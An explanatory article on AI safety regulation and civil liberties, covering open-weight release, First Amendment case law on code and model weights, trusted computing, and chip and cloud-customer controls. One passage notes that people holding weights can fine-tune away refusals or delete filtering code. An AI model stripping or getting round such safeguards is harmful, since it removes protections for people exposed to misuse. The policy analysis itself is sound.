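# AI safety regulation and civil liberties: open-weight models, open computing and the case for and against restriction

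## What open release means and which liberties regulation touches

AI safety regulation aims to stop capable models from helping people attack computer networks or build biological weapons, and to limit the damage when a model malfunctions. Most of the rules that legislators have proposed or passed apply to the companies that build the models. Some also affect people who publish software, run it on their own machines or build on work that others have shared, which brings AI safety into a much older debate about civil liberties. The conflict is sharpest over models that anyone may download, because a company can obey an order to change or switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't do the same to copies that other people have downloaded.

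### From a hosted model to open-source AI

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, which a program adjusts during training until the model predicts its training data well. The weights then hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Anyone who has a copy and the code for running it can use the model without the developer's help. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples, usually at a small fraction of the original cost.

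Developers can choose from several levels of access to a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six, and Bengio and colleagues list seven. At the closed end, a company keeps the model entirely to itself, as Google did with Flamingo. The next step is a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, which stays on the provider's computers. Users reach it over the internet, through an app or an interface (an API) that lets their own programs send it requests. They don't need a powerful computer to use it, but every request passes through the provider's machines and they have no say in when the model changes. The provider can watch for misuse, block an account, repair a fault for all users at once or withdraw the model altogether. Some providers also offer fine-tuning of a hosted model, so customers can shape its behaviour without holding the weights.

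Users of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, receive the model file itself. They can run it on their own hardware, so that sensitive data never leaves the building, and keep the same version for as long as they like. They can also inspect the weights, fine-tune them for a minority language or for medical notes, and share the altered version. The US telecommunications agency NTIA (2024) listed small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals among those who benefit. But the developer can no longer see what users do with the model or make them install a correction. Its remaining control is the licence, which is weak. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese users put Meta's models to military purposes although the licence expressly forbade it.

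The term "open source", often applied to such models, has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published a definition for AI. Under it, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Some data, such as medical records, may stay private, but the developer must describe it in detail. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists Pythia, OLMo and T5 among the models that passed a trial of the definition, and Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral among those that failed. The organisation adds that these results are not certifications.

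At this last step the user can find out why a model behaves as it does and rebuild it. The developer loses trade secrets and the right to restrict what others do with the system. The licence cannot forbid weapons work, for instance, because users must be free to use the system for any purpose, but it can require people who share a modified version to do so under the same terms. BLOOM, whose makers published the weights, data and code but restricted certain uses, would probably have passed the trial with different licence terms.

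These steps differ greatly in how they affect safety. The developer loses nearly all control once the weights can be downloaded, and publishing the code and data afterwards reveals secrets but gives up little further control. Özcan and colleagues therefore treat access to the weights as the main concern for governance, ahead of the licence terms.

### Why release cannot be undone

Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse. A determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere, and products that other firms have built on the model keep its flaws. If a developer discovers a month after release that its model gives working advice on growing a pathogen, it can publish a corrected version, but people who might misuse the original have no reason to switch.

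The training and filters meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests do not reliably survive release either. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the refusals away or delete the filtering code. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning fine-tuning accidentally weakened a model's safety training, sometimes without standard tests detecting the change. Thieves who copied a hosted model's weights could remove its safeguards too, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

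The safety side argues that a government or company that wrongly withholds a model can release it later, but nobody can take back a model that a company wrongly releases. It also argues that people who never chose to be involved with AI have a claim to protection from those who would use it against them. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button" and that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far does not prove safety.

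The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on these freedoms, allows states to restrict expression to protect the rights of others, national security, public order or public health, as the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains.

Wrongly delaying a release can cause losses that nobody can recover, such as a year of research that did not happen, so the gap between this error and wrongly allowing a release is smaller than it first looks. The comparison also depends on the release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. There is no serious doubt, though, that copies of a released model stay in circulation.

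### The liberties in dispute

The liberty side's basic claim is that people may publish, read and compute without giving anyone a reason, and that a state that wants to stop them has to justify itself. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, argues that the greater danger at present is the harm restrictions on open models would do to innovation and liberty. It also values open models as a defence against governments that might interfere with access to information. That argument concerns power as well as personal freedom. Solaiman, writing from Hugging Face, described the tension between concentrating power and mitigating risk as the central trade-off in any release.

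"Liberty" covers several different things here, and a rule may burden one while leaving the others alone:

- Publishing and receiving information. A student fine-tunes a translation model and posts the weights, and a teacher in another country downloads them. The Covenant protects both of them, since its right to free expression covers looking for information and ideas, receiving them and passing them on, across borders as well as within one country. Whether a file of weights counts as information in this sense is contested.
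- Owning and using a computer. Someone buys a graphics card and runs a downloaded model at home, with no account and nobody's permission. The Covenant has no article on computers. The nearest protection is the UN Human Rights Committee's view that freedom of expression extends to the means of dissemination, electronic ones included.
- Privacy. A lawyer summarises client files with a model on an office machine, and no outside company ever receives them.
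- Research freedom. A university group retrains a model to measure how easily its safeguards come off. The provider of a hosted model could forbid that experiment or simply not offer the access it needs.
- Fair procedure before the state forbids something. A developer applies for permission to release a model and hears nothing for a year. American courts have dealt with this problem before, in film censorship. According to FindLaw's *Prior Restraint and the First Amendment*, a licensing body must carry the burden of proof in court and may hold up publication only for a brief, specified period, and prompt judicial review must be available.

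### The tools of regulation

Governments have a range of instruments, which run roughly from mild to severe.

| Tool | What the state does | On whom or what it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Orders developers to disclose how they built a model and what risks they found | The developer |
| Mandatory testing | Orders developers to check a model for dangerous capabilities, usually before release | The developer |
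| Liability | Makes someone pay after harm has occurred | The developer, the user who did the harm, or both |
| Licensing | Forbids developing or releasing a model without prior permission | The developer, and the user if use also needs a permit |
| Controls on hardware | Limits who may buy or rent powerful chips, or what those chips will do | The machine, and through it every user |
| Outright bans | Forbids a type of model or release altogether | The developer, and the user if possession is an offence |

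The order is only approximate. Liability leaves everyone free to publish, but a small developer who cannot predict what strangers will do with its weights may fear an open-ended claim for damages more than a compulsory test. Bengio and colleagues note that it remains unclear who should be responsible when an open-weight model causes harm after someone else has modified it. Export controls are a form of licensing that covers sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals.

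Legislators can narrow most of these tools with a compute threshold, so that a duty applies only to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. This exempts students and small firms, at least while dangerous models remain expensive to train.

Controls on hardware affect even people who have never handled a dangerous model, because the same chip can render a film or train a model. Know-your-customer rules, for example, require companies that rent out computers over the internet to identify their customers and sometimes report them. These rules can reduce customers' privacy somewhat even if they don't prohibit customers from doing anything.

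A rule can also burden open models the most without mentioning them. A duty to monitor users or withdraw a faulty version is routine for the provider of a hosted model but impossible for the developer of an open-weight model to fulfil, so it effectively bans open release unless the drafters make an exception. According to Özcan and colleagues, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges how hard monitoring becomes after an open release and emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users.

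### How courts weigh a restriction

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a ban or permission requirement that stops speech in advance rather than penalising it afterwards. This suspicion goes back to the English licensing system that expired in 1695, under which printers needed a licence and could publish nothing without approval from church or state. Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* sets out the modern rule, a heavy presumption that any such restraint is unconstitutional. However, permit systems can be valid if the official decides only the time, place and manner of speech. When the Supreme Court refused in 1971 to stop newspapers from printing classified papers on the Vietnam War, at least five of the nine justices accepted that some prior restraints could be lawful.

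In a 1979 case closer to the AI dispute, the government obtained an order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article that officials claimed would reveal information about nuclear weapons. The order ended when others published the same information, and no higher court ever ruled on it. Supporters of restriction can point out that a judge was willing to halt publication for security, while opponents can point out that the order became pointless once the information was public.

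If a law is not a prior restraint, whether it survives depends largely on the level of scrutiny courts apply. A law that targets speech because of its content faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. A law that restricts speech for some other reason faces intermediate scrutiny, which it survives if it advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

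The level of scrutiny decided a recent case about a Texas law that required pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because filtering software on children's devices would have restricted adults less. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), six U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, which they held did not require Texas to choose the least restrictive means. The three dissenters wanted strict scrutiny but thought the law might well survive it.

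The law is less settled for rules that mainly govern conduct and burden speech only incidentally. The Congressional Research Service (2025), in *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, reports that the Supreme Court has sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny to them and sometimes a standard close to the most lenient one, which requires only a reasonable link to a legitimate interest. Much AI regulation could fall into this category, including a ban on posting the weights of models that can help design pathogens. If a court saw the ban as aimed at the content of speech, a challenger could point to a less restrictive alternative, such as requiring laboratories that sell DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the government would have to explain why that alternative was inadequate. If the court instead saw the ban as regulating what software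 does, the existence of an alternative would not decide the case.

Human rights law applies one test, rather than tiers of scrutiny, to every restriction on expression. The restriction must rest on a law precise enough for people to follow, serve one of the grounds listed in the Covenant, and be necessary and proportionate. According to the Committee, as quoted by Media Defence, proportionality includes choosing the least intrusive instrument that will work. That makes the test closer to strict than to intermediate scrutiny, but it applies whether or not a law targets content.

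## The encryption cases of the 1990s and whether model weights are speech

Disputes over encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, first led American courts to consider whether a computer program counts as speech. For decades, mainly governments and armies used and studied encryption. By the 1990s university researchers were publishing work on it and companies needed it for online trade, but the US government still regulated it as a weapon. The resulting cases support a narrower claim than opponents of restrictions on open models often make when they cite the cases as proof that the state can't stop people from posting weights.

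### Encryption as a munition

The State Department listed strong encryption software as a munition, alongside missiles and tanks, and nobody could export it without a licence. In evidence that appears in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), an official explained the policy by saying that the United States gathered intelligence by intercepting foreign messages, and that the spread of encryption would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide theirs.

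The rules affected people who had nothing to do with the arms trade. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators looked into whether he had exported a munition for about three years. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court ruled on whether he had broken the law.

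Meanwhile, in 1993, the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that was meant to give people strong encryption while still letting the government listen in. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves and decrypt the call. Companies did not have to use it. Civil liberties groups objected to the government holding keys to the conversations of people not suspected of any crime, and foreign buyers had little reason to want a phone that American officials could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a skilled user could bypass the police access and keep the encryption. Hardly anyone bought the phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

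In December 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, but exporters still needed a licence. As the Ninth Circuit described the new rules, "export" included putting a program on a website that people abroad could reach, unless the publisher took adequate precautions to keep them out. The Commerce Department exempted other software if it was already public, came from basic research or was available from foreign sources, but none of these exemptions applied to encryption. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

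The export rules on encryption exempted printed code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, learned that he could send a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code abroad without a licence, but would need one to send the chapter electronically if it contained controlled software. This distinction seems to have achieved little, since anyone abroad could scan the page or type in the code. The government evidently saw the problem too, because it reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

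### Why the controls fell

In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export most consumer encryption after a technical review, and let people post publicly available encryption source code online if they notified the government. Commercial pressure was probably the main cause. American firms had been shipping weakened versions of their products overseas while competitors in more than thirty other countries sold encryption too. Banks and online shops wanted strong encryption everywhere. A majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to lift the controls.

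The controls that officials were defending were also failing. They kept exported products weak but did not stop anyone who looked for strong ones from getting them. The rules allowed PGP's publisher to export the program's source code in print, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a printed edition and rebuilt the program from it. A year later, a purpose-built machine took less than three days to crack a message encrypted with the government's own standard, which used 56-bit keys.

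The courts' contribution is harder to judge. A trial judge ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, and in August 1997 she barred the government from enforcing the rules against him or anyone else who wanted to use or publish his program. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she suspended that order two weeks later, pending appeal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her on May 6, 1999. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) predicted that the administration would have to rethink its whole approach if the decision remained law, but called that "a huge 'if'".

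When the White House announced the relaxation that September, an appeals court ruling against the government still stood. But the White House had already loosened the rules for banks and some other users in 1998, before any appeals court had ruled against it. Commercial pressure and the futility of the controls would probably have ended most of them even without the lawsuits. Litigation may have mattered more for free source code, which had no large industry lobbying for it.

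### What the appeals courts held

Bernstein had devised his encryption method, Snuffle, as a doctoral student. He described it in an academic paper, in a program and in English instructions that restated the program line by line. The State Department at first told him he needed a licence for all three. After he sued, it conceded that he could publish the paper.

The two-judge Ninth Circuit majority relied on the difference between source code and object code. A programmer writes source code in a language that other programmers can read, and another program translates it into object code, which the machine executes. The majority found that cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely and to let colleagues check them, so requiring a licence to publish it burdened scientific expression. It held the licensing scheme unconstitutional because the scheme gave officials unlimited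 discretion and applicants no adequate procedure. The majority did not hold that all software is speech, and it expressed no view on object code. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought encryption source code was a tool for building an encryption machine, even if academics sometimes used it to explain one.

This opinion is no longer binding, though lawyers can still quote its reasoning. In an order of September 30, 1999, also titled *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the court's chief judge withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. They never did, because the new export rules made the rehearing moot.

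The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, held that the First Amendment protects source code even though it also makes a computer do something. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They said courts should consider what the code does when deciding whether the government's reasons for restricting it are good enough. The judges called for intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will reduce them directly. They added that national security can outweigh protected speech. They sent the case back for the trial court to consider the amended rules, without deciding whether those rules were valid.

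The next appeal concerned a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs, which let people copy films. Eric Corley had posted its code, and eight film studios sued him under a copyright law that forbids distributing such tools. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that the First Amendment can protect computer code but upheld the ban on posting this program. The court said protection depends on whom or what the programmer is addressing. Instructions to a computer are never protected, code offered to an ordinary user may be, and code that another programmer can read is, even if it is object code. The copyright law was valid because it applied to the program's ability to unlock a disc, not to the information its code conveyed to readers. Requiring a user to click a button did not make that ability speech.

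Code counts as speech under the First Amendment, but neither Junger nor Corley won a ruling that the government had to let him publish. Under the decisions that still stand, a publisher can challenge a restriction in court, but the government can still win by showing that it is regulating what the program does.

### The gun files

A similar dispute arose over designs for plastic guns. In 2013 the State Department used its arms-export rules against Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making firearms on a 3D printer. The company sued, and the department settled in 2018. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that in the same year New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop, and the state made it a crime to give such files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a licensed gun manufacturer.

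In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, decided on February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit's judges rejected Defense Distributed's argument that all computer code is protected expression. They held that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code" that nobody uses or intends to use for expression. They thought *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score failed because a score has no purely functional use. They also borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example that kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to communicate the idea of doing so, but the Constitution does not protect it.

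Under this decision, a court must consider in each case what kind of code is involved, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. Defense Distributed's complaint listed file types without explaining what each file did or which ones the New Jersey law covered, and the company turned down a chance to add those facts. The judges therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether code for a printable gun is speech. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision improves technology companies' chances of claiming protection for code if they can convince a judge that the code is expressive.

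The company has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers any code that communicates, or only code with some further sign of expressiveness, and says the appeals courts now disagree. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026), an article on a gun-rights site, reports that the Court has told New Jersey to reply by October 26. A single justice can ask for a reply, so this signals little more than interest. The petition also raises a procedural dispute over whether the case belongs in Texas, which the Court could take up without addressing code.

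### Whether anyone writes or reads weights

As of early October 2026, no American appeals court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment covers model weights. Lawyers argue from the source-code cases, and the comparison is weakest on authorship. Bernstein wrote Snuffle line by line, but a model's weights are produced by training, and the engineers who trained it generally can't say why a particular weight has the value it does. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls source code "far more expressive than opaque model weights". Trevino and Nikolich (2026) go further in *Securing the Weights*, arguing that weights should not receive First Amendment protection.

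Those who consider weights speech reply that a photographer doesn't place each grain of the image either. Developers select the training data and then fine-tune the model to be blunt or polite, or to handle political questions in a certain way. In a 2024 case about state laws challenged by the trade group NetChoice, the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to display as expressive. A separate essay in Lawfare interprets that decision as a warning that laws aimed at large language models regulate "pure speech". The argument is fairly strong for choices the developer made, but much weaker for abilities the developer never sought and discovered only in testing, such as finding flaws in banking software. Safety rules often target those abilities.

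A person who opens a weights file sees long tables of numbers, so weights look more like object code than source code. That doesn't rule out First Amendment protection, because the judges in *Corley* protected object code on the ground that some programmers can get information from it. Researchers also get information from weights, by tracing which parts of a model respond to a given idea or comparing two versions to see what fine-tuning changed. Export law may provide a little more support. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, giving someone access to weights probably counts as releasing technology, which in export law means revealing something about how an item works.

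But a biologist can learn a great deal from a virus, and nobody thinks that mailing a vial of it is speech. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the possibility of learning from an object isn't enough to make its release speech. The publisher has to show that the release communicates ideas.

### Publishing an idea or delivering a tool

Suppose a university group posts a small model with a paper on how it learns grammar, so that others can repeat the measurements. This is close to what Bernstein wanted to do, and a court that followed either *Junger* or the Third Circuit could find that the First Amendment covers it. If a company instead posts a model for businesses to install as a customer-service assistant, most recipients will never look at the weights. They want the program to answer customers, and in the Second Circuit's terms the company is offering a working product to ordinary users.

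A released file usually serves both purposes. Llama's users, for example, included academics who studied it and firms that simply ran it. A court would therefore have to decide whether to judge a release by its best use or its typical one. *Junger* favours the publisher, because it was enough for the judges that source code *can* carry ideas. The Third Circuit, by contrast, requires evidence about the particular use. Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to settle this disagreement in a case about 3D-printed guns, and the ruling could also have a large effect on AI.

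Advocates of open release have often stated the legal position carefully. A 2024 comment to the US government, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and Mozilla and quoted by Lawfare, said that courts "may find" that export controls on publishing weights raise First Amendment problems. In its own comments, CDT (2024) told officials that they might need to tailor their policies to fit the First Amendment. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) was firmer, stating that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict publishing and using open models. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong forum post, describes "longstanding First Amendment protections for code as speech" as a real barrier to restriction. The word "longstanding" overstates the case law, because the *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn and the First Amendment challenge in *Corley*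 failed.

### The rights of users

Even if a developer says nothing by releasing weights, the people who download them may have rights of their own. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The justices relied on the recipients' rights, since the foreign governments sending the mail had no First Amendment claim. An American user could try the same argument for a foreign model. The judges in *Bernstein*, by contrast, said they were concerned with the author's right to speak, not foreigners' right to hear him.

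Users, though, mostly want to receive the text that the model will write, and the status of that text is also disputed. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reports that the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to call a language model's output speech, and that the case then settled. Lyons thinks many outputs are protected. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues the same and calls the judge's position contrary to "law and logic". Peter Salib, in the *Washington University Law Review*, takes a middle position closer to the regulators' side. He argues that outputs belong with activities and equipment that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. The state may regulate these more freely than speech, but it must still justify the regulation.

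Salib's comparison seems the better fit for weights. A downloaded model hasn't produced any text yet, and someone may later use it to draft a sermon or a phishing email. The comparison also makes the user's claim depend on what other models are available. People would lose a privacy that hosted models can't offer if a law stopped them from running any language model on their own machines, but a law that withheld one unusually dangerous model would leave them with hundreds of others.

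### What a licence to publish would face

Suppose Congress required developers to get a licence before releasing the weights of any model that scores above a set threshold on tests of dangerous ability. If a court decided that the weights were purely functional, the First Amendment would not apply and the law would probably survive. If the court decided otherwise, the developer could challenge both the licence requirement and the reason for refusing a licence.

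Congress could meet much of the objection to requiring permission before release by drafting the statute carefully. The licensing scheme in *Bernstein* had no real standard for refusals, no firm deadline and no judicial review. A new statute could specify the tests and the failing score, give the agency 60 days to decide and let the developer challenge a refusal in court. If the court regards the release as speech, the requirement would still be a prior restraint and presumptively invalid. Supporters would argue that the presumption is weaker for a rule about what software can do.

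That argument is harder to make for a language model than for Corley's program, because his code performed an act, unlocking a disc, while a language model's function is to produce text that people read. If officials refuse a licence because a model explains how to make a pathogen more infectious, they are objecting to information, and the Lawfare essay on pure speech concludes that strict scrutiny should apply. If they refuse because the model can break into computer networks without help, they are objecting to conduct, and *Corley* is a good precedent. Rules on hacking may therefore be easier to defend than rules on biological advice. The essay's argument covers only large language models, not systems built only to play Go or fold proteins. Specialised biological design tools, which produce molecular structures instead of prose, therefore have a weaker claim to be speech.

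Strict scrutiny wouldn't necessarily defeat the law. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training and advising foreign terrorist organisations, even though the training consisted of speech and the justices applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny. According to Lawfare's essay on AI safety laws, courts will probably use a deferential test, often intermediate scrutiny, for most rules on weights and outputs. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government would need evidence that the danger is real and that the licence would reduce it. That evidence would be hard to produce if an equally capable model were already free to download.

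Under current case law, a narrow licensing rule based on a model's tested hacking ability would have a reasonable chance of surviving in court. A rule that let officials refuse a licence for anything they thought harmful to national security would probably fail. Both predictions assume that the Supreme Court doesn't change the law when it considers the files for 3D-printed guns.

### How far the encryption analogy goes

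The government couldn't recall the encryption program PGP after people had posted it abroad, just as it can't recall model weights that people have downloaded. In both cases, if foreigners publish something just as good, a rule that binds only Americans loses them customers and achieves little. Ordinary people also use both encryption and open models for privacy.

Restricting a protective technology can also do lasting damage. In 2015, fifteen years after the encryption export controls were relaxed, security researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak keys that companies had built to comply with them. That is a reason for caution about withholding AI models from network defenders.

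Encryption and AI models differ, however, in what they let a bad actor do. Encryption mainly protects its user, for example by hiding a terrorist's plans, whereas a sufficiently capable model could help make those plans or carry out part of an attack on a computer network. Officials in the 1990s feared losing a source of intelligence, but the fear now is that users will gain new means of attack. This fear may be wrong, but the harmless outcome of the 1990s is little evidence either way.

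Leading AI models are also much harder to produce than encryption software. Bernstein wrote Snuffle as a student, and other mathematicians around the world could do comparable work from published papers. Training a leading model costs far more than a student could afford, and readers can't rebuild one from a paper describing it. Printing and scanning the weights wouldn't work either, because a model with 100 billion weights would fill 20 million pages at 5,000 numbers to a page. Since only a few companies can make a leading model, a government has a better chance of stopping its first release than it had with encryption. How much that would achieve depends on whether a developer in another country has already released something similar. Foreign firms were already selling strong encryption in the 1990s, but whether a foreign equivalent exists can change with each new AI model.

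## General-purpose computers, from copy protection to controls on AI chips

The film studios won their case over the DVD program, but a ban on posting it did not stop people from using the copies they already had. To stop them, a company or government has to control the computers that run the program. Publishers and software firms began trying to control people's computers in the 1990s, and their opponents developed many of the arguments that people now make about AI chips.

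### Copy protection and the owner of the machine

Richard Stallman, the programmer who founded the free software movement, wrote a short story, *The Right to Read* (1997), about where he thought copy protection would lead. A student named Dan Halbert hesitates to lend his computer to a classmate who needs it, because she might read his books. Publishers license each book to one reader, and a program called a copyright monitor reports who reads what to a central office. Another classmate gets around the monitor with a debugger, an ordinary tool that lets programmers step through a running program. Debuggers are illegal in the story because they can be used this way.

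The authorities in the story ban debuggers, which have nothing to do with copying books, because monitoring software is useless if the computer's owner can switch it off. In 1998 Congress passed a milder ban, on unlocking tools, and the studios later used that law against Corley.

A year later, Intel, Microsoft, IBM and other companies began designing a security chip for ordinary PCs, under the name trusted computing. As the PC starts, the chip stores a fingerprint of each piece of software that loads. It can then sign the list of fingerprints with a secret key that the owner can't extract, and send the signed list to an outside service. This is called remote attestation. A bank could use it to check that a customer's PC has no virus, and a film service could use it to turn away anyone whose player can save a copy.

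Owners could still run what they liked, but the chip prevented them from concealing it from outsiders, who could refuse to deal with them. Stallman called the scheme "treacherous computing". Its defenders answered that owners also need to know whether someone has tampered with their machines. In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise that he called owner override. It would let someone sitting at the computer choose what the chip reported, but would not let a virus do so. This would have kept most of the security benefit and removed outsiders' power over owners, but the industry did not adopt it. Microsoft dropped most of its ambitious plans for the technology, and PC makers kept installing the chips, which most people use for little more than encrypting their disks.

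### Doctorow's argument

The novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow extended the argument beyond copyright in a talk at a hackers' congress in Berlin in December 2011. According to *Cory Doctorow at 28c3* (Williamson, 2012), he called the fight over copying only "a skirmish" and expected other industries and governments to make similar demands.

*The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011) argues that a rule against one program puts spyware on everybody's computer, including the computers of people who never wanted the program. A general-purpose computer performs a small set of basic operations, such as adding two numbers or copying one from memory, and programmers build every program out of them. A program that copies films uses the same operations as one that does a household's accounts. Nobody knows how to make a computer that runs every program except the one a legislator wants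 to forbid. Engineers can only add another program that watches for the forbidden one and blocks it. An owner who wants the forbidden program will try to delete the blocking program, so its makers have to hide it or make it impossible to remove.

Doctorow also argued that this spyware makes computers less safe. In 2005 Sony's music division sold CDs that secretly installed copy-protection software on customers' PCs and kept it hidden. Virus writers soon used the same software to hide their viruses.

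Nvidia, whose graphics cards developed into today's AI chips, later tried to build almost exactly the machine that Doctorow said nobody could build. In 2021 it wanted its cards to go to gamers instead of cryptocurrency miners, so it designed cards that slowed down when they detected one kind of mining. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 miners could get full speed from the restricted cards. That failure did little harm, but a similar limit meant to stop someone from designing a pathogen would need to be much harder to bypass.

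Doctorow acknowledged that some programs could be harmful. In a passage that the novelist William Hertling reproduced, he said that some future programs "will even freak me out" and that people who want to limit computers would find a receptive audience. He wanted society to reduce the harm "without recourse to spyware", a phrase that appears in Singularity Weblog's *Copyright Was Just The Beginning*, but he had no general method for doing so.

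His argument is strong against banning a program that any computer can run, but much weaker against banning something that needs ten thousand specialised chips in a building with its own electricity supply, because an inspector can find the building without looking at anyone's software.

### Why AI governance turned to hardware

That difference is why many AI governance researchers want to regulate chips. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list four properties that make computing power easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models:

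- Detectability. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which is hard to hide.
- Excludability. A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can pass it on.
- Quantifiability. Officials can count chips and calculate how many operations they perform.
- A concentrated supply chain. Most AI chips come from Nvidia's designs, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

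These properties let a government see who can train a large model and influence who does. Sastry and colleagues warned that badly designed controls could damage privacy and concentrate power, and they recommended exempting small-scale computing.

The recommendation is practical as well as principled, because the properties that make hardware controllable weaken at smaller scales. A data centre shows up in electricity records and satellite pictures, but one graphics card in a bedroom doesn't. Hardware controls therefore work best on large facilities, where they also intrude least on individuals.

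### Identity checks for cloud customers

People who need a thousand chips for a month usually rent them from a cloud provider, so one group of rules requires providers to identify their customers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American providers verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden added foreign resellers and AI training to the plan in October 2023, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024).

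The rule that the department proposed in January 2024 would have required providers to collect basic details about every customer, such as name, address and means of payment, and to verify the identity of foreign customers. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, says providers would also have had to report any transaction that could let a foreigner train a large model suited to malicious hacking. Americans were exempt from verification and reporting, but they would have lost some anonymity too, because a provider can't tell that a customer is American without asking. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025.

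The department has since added customer checks to its export controls. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register made some chip exports to China conditional on the buyer screening its own customers, to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. A much wider rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. That amount is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A foreign data centre that takes on such customers after buying its chips needs its own licence.

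The data centre must find out who owns its customers, and the supplier must obtain and keep records of those checks. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. The rule exempts computing used only for certain commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. A Berlin start-up with German owners that rents four chips needs no licence, though its provider may well ask who owns it.

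These checks cover who owns the customer and don't require anyone to read the customer's prompts or code, so they are much less intrusive than the spyware Doctorow feared. However, their legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department used to say its export rules didn't apply to renting out computing power, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The department had also asked Congress for a law granting the power it now appears to claim. If the new interpretation survives, a later administration could lower the limit or add countries without a vote in Congress.

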